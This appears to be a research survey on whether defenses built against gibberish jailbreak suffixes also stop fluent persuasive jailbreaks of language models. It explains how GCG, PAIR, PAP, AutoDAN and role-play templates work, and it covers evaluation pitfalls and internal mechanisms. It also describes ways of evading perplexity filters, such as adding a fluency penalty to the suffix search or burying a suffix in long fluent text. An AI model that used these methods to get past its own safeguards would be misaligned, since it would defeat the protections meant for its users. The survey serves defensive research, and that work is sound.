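# Do Defenses Against Gibberish Optimized Prompts Also Stop Fluent Persuasive Attacks?

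## The range of jailbreak prompts and how defenses are scored

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks contain a string of tokens (the word fragments and symbols a model reads and writes) that looks like gibberish and was found by a computer search. Others are ordinary prose that tells a story, assigns the model a character or argues for an answer. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy observe in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) that most defenses were designed for and tested on attacks generated by software. A defense that stops gibberish may not stop fluent prose, so evaluators have to test it on each separately.

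A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, using human or machine feedback, to refuse certain requests. Refusal training makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request but does not remove its ability to answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why a prompt can still get the model to answer. The first is "competing objectives", in which the prompt makes refusal conflict with the model's other training. For example, if a user demands that the reply begin with an enthusiastic acceptance, instruction training makes the model likely to write that opening, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow. When Wei and colleagues changed the demanded opening to a plain "Hello!", the attack on GPT-4 stopped working.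 The second is "mismatched generalization", in which the prompt takes a form that pretraining covered but refusal training did not, such as an encoding the model has learned to read.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives a more mechanical explanation. It finds that refusal training mostly changes a model's output probabilities over the first few tokens of the reply, so protection falls away once a reply begins with anything other than a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way. These explanations are partly conjecture. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the specific reasons for failure "insufficiently understood".

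### From gibberish to conversation

The least readable attacks append a gibberish suffix to a request. The standard way to find one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The request stays as it is, and the search looks for the suffix *s* that minimizes

$$-\log p(\text{[compliant opening]} \mid \text{[request]} + s)$$

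where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a reply starting with the compliant opening. The formula contains no term for meaning or readability, and none for the rest of the answer. Zou and colleagues rely on the model to continue as it began. They have the opening restate the request, because a suffix could otherwise raise the chance of a cheerful first word simply by changing the subject. At each step the method uses the model's gradients (the direction in which each possible change would move the score) to pick promising token swaps, tries a batch of them and keeps the best.

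GCG therefore needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can inspect the model's internal numbers. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies, but a suffix found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. Zou and colleagues obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviors from Vicuna, an open model. Using suffixes built on other models, they reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 2.1% on Claude.

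Gibberish is a by-product of this search, and a modified search can avoid it. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a second goal, that each new token should also be likely according to a language model. The method writes the suffix from left to right and weighs both goals at every token. When grammar allows many continuations, it uses the jailbreaking goal to choose among them, and when grammar allows only one, it uses that one. The resulting suffixes had lower perplexity than typical harmless prompts, meaning that a language model assigned them a higher probability. A different method, also called AutoDAN but developed by other researchers, produces readable prompts with a genetic algorithm and is the one that usually appears in benchmark comparisons.

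Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues describe in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), doesn't use gradients. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a third program scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacking model receives the prompt, reply and score, and writes another prompt. Its instructions steer it toward logical appeals, endorsement by authorities or role-play. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such exchanges per request, each up to three rounds long, for at most 90 queries, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna and GCG on 56%; on Llama 2, which has much stronger refusal training, the figures were 4% and 2%. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) extends this loop into a method called TAP, which generates several rewrites at each step and discards the weak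 ones.

Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) draw on research into human persuasion. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and neighboring fields and sorted them into 13 strategies. The techniques range from evidence and expert endorsement to false promises and threats. They then fine-tuned a model to rewrite any request using a named technique. The basic version does not optimize prompts against the target model. A stronger version learns from successful rewrites and tries the techniques in turn. It exceeded a 92% success rate within ten trials on three models.

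Role-play templates are older and cruder. A template is a fixed text with a slot for the [request], and it usually tells the model to act as a character without rules. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Because templates circulate publicly, developers can train against them or block them by name. When Chao and colleagues tried ten of the most popular ones, the average success rate was 56% on Vicuna, 3% on GPT-4 and zero on Llama 2. *TERM* (2026), a defense paper, still includes a template among its seven test attacks.

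The last family is human conversation over several turns. A person can start with a harmless subject and steer gradually, so that no single message looks objectionable, and can change course after a refusal. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) provides 537 successful jailbreak conversations by hired experts, containing 2,912 prompts. It criticizes earlier work for testing defenses mostly on single messages.

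Everything from the readable suffixes onward counts as a fluent attack, whether a person or a program wrote it. But fluency is a poor guide to how an attack was made. Zhu's suffixes read as English, though a gradient search against one model produced them. PAIR's prompts read better still, and each was kept because it worked on a particular target. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that screen prompts, leaves out both GCG and PAIR on the ground that their prompts are tied to the model used to find them. A gibberish suffix can also be copied from one model and used against another it was never tuned to. Chao and colleagues measured how well prompts found on Vicuna worked on other models. On GPT-3.5 the success rates were close, at 57% for GCG and 52% for PAIR, but on GPT-4 they were 4% for GCG and 27% for PAIR.

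A drop in PAIR's success against a defended model could mean that the model now recognizes harmful requests written in fluent prose, or only that the defense has disrupted a prompt fitted closely to the undefended model. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with GCG and reserve the term "semantic" for jailbreaks that meet two conditions. The text must be as probable as ordinary prose, and it must have no compact part whose removal would make the jailbreak fail. By that standard, a readable suffix is fluent but not semantic, because deleting it leaves a bare request that the model would refuse.

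In the attack described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), the attacker makes many copies of a request, applies small random changes to each, such as altered capitals or scrambled letters, and submits them until one gets through. The attack belongs at neither end of the range, because the text looks damaged but isn't optimized by a search and contains no argument. It works because a model's replies vary between samples and between spellings. In tests on 159 requests, the random changes worked better than resubmitting the unchanged request up to 500 times. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fitted a power law to the growth in success with the number of tries, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the data do not follow a clean one.

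### Attack success rate and what it leaves out

The usual score for all these attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, so a lower ASR means a better defense. Because there are thousands of replies to read, a program nearly always judges which ones count as harmful. This judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a small classifier, or a large language model with written criteria.

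Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built HarmBench to supply a common set of requests and a common judge, because earlier papers had used at least nine incompatible test setups. It has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them in text alone and the rest with images. Developers of attacks and defenses may tune on 100 of these and must leave the other 410 for the final test. Except in copyright cases, the judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. It counts an attack as successful if the tested model clearly tried to do what was asked, even badly, such as by writing malicious code that doesn't work. This rule keeps a weak model from looking safe merely because it is incompetent. The first round tested 18 attacks against 33 models and defenses. Every attack did poorly against at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack, including a model that the HarmBench team had trained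 on GCG suffixes.

A static evaluation uses attack prompts prepared without regard to the defense. *TERM* does this, testing every defense on a given model against the same saved prompts. This makes the defenses easy to compare but gives the attacker no chance to react. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker designs or tunes the attack for the particular defense. The same attack can be used with or without adaptation. PAIR prompts saved from an undefended model make a static test, whereas PAIR running live against the defended model can at least respond to its refusals. Static tests are enough to show that a defense fails. Pratap and colleagues chose one for that reason, arguing that if a defense fails against publicly available prompts, no one can claim it would withstand cleverer ones. But a good static score gives only an upper limit on how well the defense will do once attackers know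 about it.

ASR also doesn't measure how a model responds to harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the most common drawback of defenses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that it occurs because harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless cues, and the model learns to refuse in response to those cues. This is a particular worry for persuasion because honest users also give reasons, cite authorities and mention their jobs. A defense could reduce the success of persuasion attacks by making the model more likely to refuse anyone who explains their request.

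### Transfer of robustness

Robustness transfers when a defense built against one kind of attack also lowers the success rate of another kind. Suppose gibberish suffixes and persuasion each succeed on 80% of requests, and developers then train the model against suffixes. Afterwards, suffixes succeed on 5% of requests and persuasion on 70%. Some robustness has transferred, because persuasion's success rate fell by an eighth, but persuasion still works on most requests. The average success rate over the two attacks drops from 80% to 37.5%, so a paper that reported only the average could present the defense as a broad success.

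Even the ten-point drop may be due to chance. On a test of 50 requests, it is a fall from 40 successes to 35, and if the two measurements are independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points either way. With the 400 text behaviors of HarmBench, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, so a ten-point drop would be harder to attribute to chance.

The number of tries per request also affects the ASR. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Suppose the persuasion figures came from ten tries per request, with all requests equally hard. An ASR of 80% would then correspond to a success rate of about 15% per try, and 70% to about 11%. The defense would have cut the success rate per try by roughly a quarter, but the ASR over ten tries would fall by only an eighth. Budgets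 in the literature vary far more widely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method 89%. GCG had received one reply per request, while the rival had received 392, enough for even a 1% chance per reply to yield a 98% chance of at least one success. The paper also reports an experiment that sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model with no jailbreak, sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes output very random, and recorded a success rate of 83%.

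Judges can do more damage than budgets, since they can reverse the order of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with the same 50 requests and scored the results in three ways. The average success rates for three of the attacks were:

| Judge | GCG | PAP | Translation into rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|
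| No refusal phrase in the reply | 66.0% | 62.0% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 62.7% |
| Large model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 26.7% | 52.7% | 2.7% |

Gibberish looks three times as dangerous as persuasion under the classifier's scoring, but only half as dangerous under the large model's. The translation column shows how a phrase list goes wrong. On one model, 31 of 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. The large model is probably the best of the three judges, but it is not independent, because the same model wrote the persuasive prompts. PAP also had five attempts per request, while GCG had one.

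Chao and colleagues had earlier checked six judges against human labels on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 88% of the time. They chose Llama Guard because it seldom raised false alarms, but it missed 47% of real jailbreaks, so PAIR's published rates are probably too low. Zeng and colleagues count only the top grade on a five-point scale of harm, which is stricter than HarmBench's test of whether the model tried to comply. Mazeika and colleagues found that with phrase-matching judges, changing only the length at which replies are cut off can move the ASR by up to 30%.

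Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge's errors can also differ between systems, which complicates measuring transfer. In their worked example, two systems each fail on half of attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed failures on the other. They suspect that gibberish suffixes provoke more rambling, off-topic replies, which judges tend to mistake for compliance. If so, part of the drop that a defense achieves against suffixes may be a drop in false alarms that would not occur with persuasive attacks. The safest comparisons therefore come from a single study that tests the same model, with and without the defense, against both kinds of attack, using the same budget and the same judge, with the judge's accuracy checked on replies to each kind.

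## Whether the two kinds of prompt exploit the same weakness

If a gibberish suffix and a persuasive prompt exploit the same weakness in a model, fixing that weakness should stop both. Otherwise, a defense against one may not stop the other. Researchers have proposed several answers to whether the weakness is the same, and some have examined models' internals to test them.

### Competing explanations

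Zeng and colleagues found that defenses built for persuasive prompts also helped against gibberish suffixes, and they suggest that every jailbreak may be a form of persuasion. If so, one defense could work against all jailbreaks, and robustness should transfer in both directions. But a gibberish suffix gives no reasons and appeals to no authority. It persuades only in the sense that it makes the model more likely to comply, which is true of any successful jailbreak. The idea gives a reason to expect transfer only if suffixes and arguments change the model's internal processing in similar ways.

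Jacob Pfau, in the online post *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, suggests that the two kinds of prompt exploit different weaknesses. "Cognition attacks" exploit quirks in how a particular model processes its input, because internal parts that are generally useful can combine badly on strange text. Examples include GCG suffixes and requests written in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. "Generalization attacks" exploit what training left unspecified. Pfau imagines a user who asks how to build a bomb because someone will kill them if they don't build one. Ordinary training on questions and answers does not settle how a model should respond. Pfau expects rewording or filtering the input to help against many cognition attacks but not against generalization attacks. More training data should steadily reduce generalization attacks,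 but its effect on cognition attacks is less clear.

Pfau offers no experiment to support the distinction, which is hard to draw. Wei and colleagues treat encodings as a gap in what refusal training covers, which would make base64 a generalization attack. A GCG suffix is similarly ambiguous, since refusal training seldom covers strings of that kind either.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, draw the line according to whether a prompt works on many models. Let *x* be a prompt and *y* a reply, with *h*(*y*) = 1 if the reply is harmful. Let *q* be the true distribution of language and *p*<sub>θ</sub> the distribution that a model with parameters θ has learned. Two quantities then describe how strongly a prompt goes with harmful text, in language at large and in one model:

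$$\tilde q(x) = \sum_{y:\,h(y)=1} q(x,y \mid h(y)=1), \qquad \tilde p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y:\,h(y)=1} p_\theta(x,y)$$

A data-specific prompt has a high $\tilde q(x)$, which makes it a natural trigger of harmful text. Because developers train different models on much the same data, such a prompt should affect them all about equally:

$$\tilde p_{\theta_i}(x) \approx \tilde q(x) \quad \text{for each model } i$$

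A model-specific prompt is a poor trigger in language at large but a good one for a single model, and it generally fails on others:

$$\tilde q(x) < \tilde p_{\theta_1}(x), \qquad \tilde p_{\theta_1}(x) \gg \tilde p_{\theta_2}(x)$$

GCG suffixes are their main example of model-specific prompts. A request reworded in the past tense is data-specific.

By Bayes' rule, $\tilde q(x)$ is proportional to how common the prompt is, multiplied by how often harmful text follows it. A gibberish suffix almost never occurs in ordinary writing, so its $\tilde q(x)$ is low however well it works. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether suffixes fail to transfer to other models. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues built attacks against Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models. Some of the prompts came from a diffusion language model, which can generate a plausible prompt for a given harmful reply.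 These prompts worked on the other models much more often than GCG suffixes did, and the group later used them as training data in a defense called distributional adversarial training.

This division doesn't separate readable prompts from gibberish. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues group PAIR with GCG as an optimization attack, so by their reasoning a defense against suffixes might also weaken PAIR but fail to stop an argument that nobody had tuned to a model. However, PAIR doesn't fit neatly with GCG. In tests by Chao and colleagues, its prompts transferred from Vicuna to GPT-4 far more often than GCG's suffixes did, so they were less tied to one model.

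### The refusal direction

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that track some property. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a direction that tracks refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, give its definition at layer ℓ as

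$$v^{\ell}_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{i,\ell}_{\text{harm}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a^{j,\ell}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The refusal direction is the average activation at the last token of a set of harmful prompts, minus the same average for a set of harmless ones. Subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore partly controls refusal and is not just a by-product of it.

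Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured how suffixes move a prompt relative to this direction. They ran GCG on four open models, 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on requests it had not been made for. Three factors helped predict success: how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the activations away from refusal, and how far it shifts them in unrelated directions.

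Of the three factors, the push away from refusal predicted success most consistently. In a regression containing all three, one standard deviation more push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by between 21 and 37 on the other models. Requests that strongly activated refusal were harder to jailbreak, and this effect was significant on three of the four models. Shifts unrelated to refusal had smaller effects, helping the attack on two models and hindering it on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

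These figures describe transfer from one request to another on the same model. The study tested transfer between only two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. All three factors predicted success when suffixes were transferred from Llama to Qwen. So few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama that no effect was statistically significant.

A persuasive prompt could also push activations away from refusal, perhaps through a different mechanism. The size of the push is weak evidence of how a suffix produces it.

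### How suffixes take over attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced that route in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes, each tuned to a single harmful request, and combined them with 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. They call this share a suffix's universality.

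A model uses attention to move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a chat model, a few fixed formatting tokens stand between the user's text and the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to these formatting tokens, and the attacks almost always failed. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made a difference.

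The suffix might have been using this route only to produce an agreeable opening, which is all that GCG optimizes for. To check, the researchers wrote the agreeable opening into the reply and blocked the route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix does more than supply the first words. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse on 300 pairs of prompts. They took what attention had delivered to the formatting tokens in a successful attack and copied it into a failed one, which then succeeded in most cases.

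They next measured how much each stretch of the prompt contributes at the last token before the reply. If *Y* is everything that attention adds there and *Y*<sub>T</sub> is the part that comes from stretch *T*, the dominance of *T* is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

and the scores of all stretches add up to 1. The comparison used 30 harmful requests with six kinds of ending: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, a demand for a harmless opening, a handwritten jailbreak that demanded cooperation, and GCG suffixes. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds, the handwritten jailbreak included. In successful attacks the request itself contributed very little. Across 350 suffixes, dominance in one of the later layers had a correlation of 0.55 with universality.

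The finding suggests that a suffix works largely by drawing the model's attention away from the request, whereas an argument presumably needs the model to take in the request. But the handwritten jailbreak in the experiment bluntly ordered the model to cooperate, and no persuasion or role-play was tested. Ben-Tov and colleagues also note that handwritten jailbreaks capture attention strongly, so the difference may be one of degree.

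They then reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to a tenth of their size. On a set of GCG prompts, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on general tests dropped by about two points at most. They ran no fluent attacks against this defense. Doing so would be a good test of the persuasion view, which implies that the defense should weaken those attacks too.

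### Suffixes and fluent prompts side by side

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) argue in *Attention Slipping* that attention drifts away from the harmful request in every kind of jailbreak. On Gemma 2 9B, a typical part of the attention mechanism gave the request about 80% of the attention it would get on its own at the start of the GCG search, and about 30% at the end. They also studied two readable attacks: the version of AutoDAN that uses a genetic algorithm, and many-shot jailbreaking, which precedes the request with many examples of an assistant complying. It is hard to trace how these attacks get from a failing prompt to a working one, so they worked backwards, replacing random portions of the text around the request with the letter x. The more of the original text they left in place, the more often the attack worked and the less attention the request received. This pattern held on four models.

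This is evidence for a shared mechanism, but it lacks a control with harmless text. Any meaningful text may draw more attention than a row of x's, so a harmless story around the request might have had the same effect. Ben-Tov's comparison did include harmless endings, and GCG suffixes differed from them.

Another approach is to ask whether a jailbreak hides the harm from the model or prevents the model from acting on it. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measure recognition and refusal separately. To measure recognition, they train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the outputs of the model's attention components. To measure refusal, they calculate how far the MLP, the other main component of each layer, shifts the model's prediction toward words of refusal. In 18 pairs of models from before and after instruction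 and safety training, probes could already detect harmfulness before the training. The training did not systematically improve this, but it strengthened the refusal step in all 18 pairs.

With these measures, Weng and colleagues compared GCG with three fluent attacks on three models. ReNeLLM, which wraps a request inside another task, scored lowest on recognition, had a weak refusal signal and succeeded most often. PAIR and AutoDAN had higher recognition scores but still produced little refusal. GCG's refusal signal was close to that of plain harmful requests. This difference between GCG and the fluent attacks may arise because the scores are averages over all of each attack's prompts, including those that failed. GCG failed more often, so its average would be close to ordinary refusal even if its successful prompts resembled PAIR's.

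In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by measuring only successful jailbreaks, though they leave out GCG. They read the refusal direction from the formatting tokens after the user's instruction, and also use a separate harmfulness direction, which earlier researchers had found at the instruction's last token. On Llama 3.1 8B, the role-play prompt DAN suppressed refusal but left harmfulness active, and PAIR did the reverse. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both.

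The two studies contradict each other on PAIR. Weng and colleagues found partial recognition and weak refusal, while Chua and colleagues found suppressed recognition and active refusal. The second result is odd because an active refusal direction ought to make the model refuse. The studies may disagree because they used different prompts or because they measured refusal differently, one from predicted words and the other from a direction in the activations. For now, there is no settled account of what PAIR does inside the model to compare with the effect of a suffix.

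Chua and colleagues found that the signals for harmfulness and refusal returned over the first 32 tokens of the reply under both DAN and PAIR, at levels like those of ordinary harmful text. Under CodeAttack, the signals were weaker but still distinct from those of harmless replies. Attacks that look different while the model reads the prompt may therefore look alike once it starts to answer, which favors defenses that act on the reply. It remains to be tested whether replies to GCG prompts show the same pattern.

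### Whether one attack's signature works on another

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether probes trained on some jailbreaks also work on others. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attempt would succeed. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. On attacks included in training, the probes' accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on two others. The team then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes generalized consistently well only on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

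Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, though they allow that a universal feature may exist that their probes were too simple to find. They also studied differences among jailbreaks in general, so their result doesn't isolate the difference between suffix attacks and persuasive ones.

Probes trained on one kind of attack can work well on similar attacks. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes to detect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model handles for a user. It used six handwritten types of injection, none of which was an optimized suffix. Probes trained on any one type mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.27 on the others, on an error measure where an uninformative probe would score 0.69. Training on a mixture of all six types reduced the error to 0.03–0.04.

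The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from steering, or changing a model's activations while it runs. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) extracted a "jailbreak vector" from the activations that a single class of jailbreak produces. Steering with this vector also made other classes of jailbreak less effective. The published version, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), adds that those other classes differed in meaning from the first. It also reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's perception of harm, and proposes this reduction as the common mechanism.

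The steering and probe results can both be true because the two experiments test different things. A probe has to recognize what makes a new attack succeed, while a steering vector only has to restore the refusal, whatever removed it. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so a vector that pushes hard enough toward refusal could stop both suffixes and role-play even if they succeed for different reasons. If the jailbreak vector worked this way, defenses that strengthen refusal itself could transfer between gibberish and fluent attacks, while detectors trained on one kind might not recognize the other.

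Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, altered the internal structure on which suffixes seem to depend. They first measured how similarly pairs of models arrange the same harmful prompts in their activations. Within a model family, GCG suffixes transferred more between models that were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so similarity can't be the general reason why suffixes transfer. They then trained models to arrange harmful prompts differently from a reference model, without using any attack prompts. On Mistral, the success rate of GCG suffixes made on other models fell from 36% to 1.1%.

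The team also ran new attacks directly against the defended models. Among the text attacks, the success rates of GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN fell the most, but TAP's success rate on Llama 3 fell only from 50% to 42%. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that TAP changes the meaning of a request and so avoids the structure they had altered. That explanation would fit Pfau's division better if PAIR had also kept most of its success, since TAP is an extension of PAIR. With 100 prompts per test, the margin of error on TAP's eight-point drop is about 14 points, so the defense may not have weakened TAP on that model.

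## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt's text is and blocks the prompt if the score is too high. It runs before the model answers and does not measure what the prompt would do inside the model. It can therefore stop both gibberish suffixes and persuasive prompts only if both look unlike ordinary writing, whether or not they exploit the same weakness.

To compute the score, a language model reads the prompt and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a prompt *x* of *n* tokens, the perplexity is

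$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The negative logarithm of a token's probability is small when the model assigned the token a high probability and large when it assigned a low one. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The scoring model can be the defended model or a separate one, often GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

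Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two perplexity filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). One blocks a prompt if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold. The other blocks it if the perplexity of any short stretch, called a window, exceeds the threshold.

An example with invented values shows how the two versions differ. Suppose each token adds 3.0 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm) to the sum in a plain request, 9.0 in gibberish, and 2.7 in a well-written persuasive paragraph. The windows are 20 tokens long.

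| Text | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest window |
|---|---|---|
| Request of 20 tokens | 20 | 20 |
| The same request with 20 gibberish tokens appended | 403 | 8,103 |
| The same suffix in a prompt with 200 fluent tokens | 35 | 8,103 |
| Persuasive paragraph | 15 | 15 |

The text in the second row averages 6.0 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of exp(6.0), or 403. In the third row, the fluent tokens lower the average to about 3.5 nats, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of 35, but a window covering just the suffix has a perplexity of exp(9.0), or 8,103. With a threshold of 1,000, the whole-prompt filter would pass all four texts, while the windowed filter would stop both prompts that contain the suffix. Neither filter could stop the persuasive paragraph without also stopping the plain request, because the paragraph has the lower perplexity.

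This dilution occurs in real attacks. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes an attack in which a template of about 500 tokens surrounds a suffix of about 25, so the suffix hardly affects the average. Scoring the prompt in windows reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the attacker in the example used only five gibberish tokens, a 20-token window would contain at least 15 fluent ones and would score no more than 90.

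### Detection of gibberish suffixes

Jain and colleagues set their thresholds at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests. The filter therefore lets all of those requests through and relies on the model to refuse them. When the team tried GCG suffixes on five open models, at most 1% of the prompts got past either version of the filter. Without a filter, the same attack succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna.

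In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. All scored above 200, excluding prompts that still contained the search's starting text, a row of exclamation marks. However, some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were very short, whereas prompts with a GCG suffix are fairly long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On test prompts, it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

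Attacks made entirely of junk tokens are even easier to detect than suffix attacks. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) studies junk sequences that draw harmful output from a model without containing a readable request. Their perplexity is even further above that of ordinary text than a suffix attack's, because the readable request in a suffix attack lowers its average.

### Searching for suffixes that pass

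An attacker who knows about the filter can look for a suffix that is both effective and probable. Jain and colleagues simulated this by adding perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term is GCG's usual goal of a compliant opening, the second penalizes improbable suffixes, and α sets the balance between them. At α = 0.1, the attack almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% of attempts passed the windowed one. At that setting, the attack succeeded about as often as a request with no suffix, and larger values of α weakened it further.

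Shorter suffixes did better at the same α. Ten-token suffixes succeeded on 52% of requests and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for 20-token suffixes. Success and passing the filter were measured separately, so we can't tell from these figures how many attempts did both.

Jain and colleagues concluded that GCG has trouble meeting both goals at once, but they left open whether a better search would. Zhu and colleagues soon supplied one with AutoDAN, which writes its suffix from left to right. They applied a filter to the suffix alone and set the threshold at 884, the level at which it would flag 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. These are the results on Vicuna for requests that the search had not used:

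| Attack | Average perplexity of the suffix | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88% | 88% |

The median user prompt had a perplexity of 126, about ten times that of an AutoDAN suffix. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. Even GCG with the penalty kept a 70% success rate behind the filter on Guanaco, a less resistant model, though Guanaco answered 28% of the harmful requests without any suffix.

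*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) produces probable suffixes with less computation. Their median perplexity was 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG. A whole-prompt filter with a threshold of 1,000 made GCG's success rate collapse but missed these suffixes. An attacker can therefore still use an optimized suffix, as long as it isn't gibberish.

### Comparing attacks that must all pass a filter

Most comparisons of attacks don't restrict the text an attack can produce, which favors gibberish that a defender's filter would have blocked. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) requires every attack to pass the same fluency test. The test uses an n-gram model, which estimates a token's probability from counts of short token sequences in a large body of text, without a neural network. The score doesn't depend on the model under attack, and a researcher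 can see exactly which sequences raised it.

After each attack had adapted to this filter, the average success rates were as follows:

| Attack | How it produces the prompt | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | Written template plus a suffix found by random search | 82% |
| GCG | Suffix found with gradients | 24% |
| AutoDAN (the genetic version) | Readable prompt evolved by a genetic algorithm | 19% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by an attacking model | 13% |
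| BEAST | Suffix built from tokens that a language model considers likely | 10% |

With a filter in place, the strongest optimized attacks still scored higher than PAIR's model-written prompts, which suggests that filtering does not solve the problem of suffix search. But an unknown part of PRS's lead comes from its written template, GCG scored only 11 points higher than PAIR, and BEAST scored lower. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, so its low score probably has little to do with the filter and mostly reflects how well the tested models resist PAIR.

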